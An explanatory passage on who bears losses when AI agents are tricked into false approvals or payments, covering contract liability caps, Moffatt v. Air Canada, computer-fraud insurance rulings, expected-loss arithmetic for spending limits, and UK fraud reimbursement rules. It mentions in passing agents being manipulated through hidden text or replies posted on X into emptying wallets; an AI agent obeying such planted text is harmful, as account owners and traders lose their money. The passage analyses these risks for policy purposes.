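The first loss falls on whoever owned the money, and the owner differs between systems. A shop that approves a false refund loses its own money. In a prediction market, traders who were right lose theirs while the platform keeps its fees. Polymarket gave no refunds after the false ruling on the Ukraine minerals deal, saying that the market hadn't failed. When somebody tricks an AI agent into emptying a wallet, the wallet's owner loses the money, even if the company that built the agent set its permissions badly.

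The owner may not be able to recover that loss from anyone else. Standard contracts for hosted models commonly limit the developer's liability to about a year's fees, so a shop that spends $3,000 a year on a model would recover at most about 1% of a $300,000 loss. US law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic payments, but generally not against payments made by someone they gave access to their account. A bank could argue that an AI agent with the customer's login details falls under that exception.

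Court rulings offer only partial guidance on who bears the loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling supports holding a company to what its model tells an honest customer, but it doesn't settle whether a trader can recover money from a platform when a third party has deceived the platform's model.

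Insurance is uncertain for similar reasons. Many companies are insured against computer fraud, but US courts have disagreed about whether this covers a payment that an employee makes because of a fake email. In 2016 one appeals court ruled against the oil company Apache, treating the email as incidental to the loss. In 2018 another ruled that an insurer had to cover $4.8 million that the software company Medidata had sent to fraudsters. The same dispute could arise when a model approves a payment after reading hidden text. An operator should check that its policy names this kind of loss before relying on it.

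### Would liability lead to better limits?

Making the operator pay for false rulings gives it a reason to choose limits that protect other people. Suppose a platform holds other people's money and has a 10% chance each year of suffering an attack. With the $100,000 daily limit, the expected loss is $30,000 a year. The $15,000 limit cuts that by $25,500, to $4,500, but costs the platform $8,000 in lost business. The lower limit is worthwhile overall, but a platform that bears only a fifth of the losses would save just $5,100, less than the $8,000, and would keep the higher limit.

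Bankr's wallets show why default settings matter. According to CryptoSlate, account owners could already stop the bot from acting on replies posted on X, but that protection was off by default. A company that had to cover thefts would have more reason to turn it on for everyone.

Liability works less well if the operator can't pay. A company with $50,000 that causes a $300,000 loss can go bankrupt and leave the victims with most of the loss, so it has little reason to prevent losses beyond what it owns. Requiring a reserve or insurance for the full $300,000 would restore some of that incentive, especially if the insurer charged less for lower limits and faster detection.

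Full compensation can also make users careless, or tempt them to stage thefts from themselves. The UK's rules on bank fraud are designed to balance these risks. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers tricked into sending a fraudster a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Banks can make customers bear the first £100 and can refuse to reimburse those who were grossly negligent. A similar rule for AI agents would have to define what counts as negligence, such as giving an agent unlimited access to a savings account.

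An operator that pays for false approvals but not for false rejections can protect itself by rejecting too many honest claims. A shop that decides refund claims already has this incentive, because it loses money by approving false claims and saves money by rejecting valid ones. Making it liable for false approvals would change nothing. Its customers would gain more from a right to have a person review a rejection, and from a penalty on the shop if the claim was valid.
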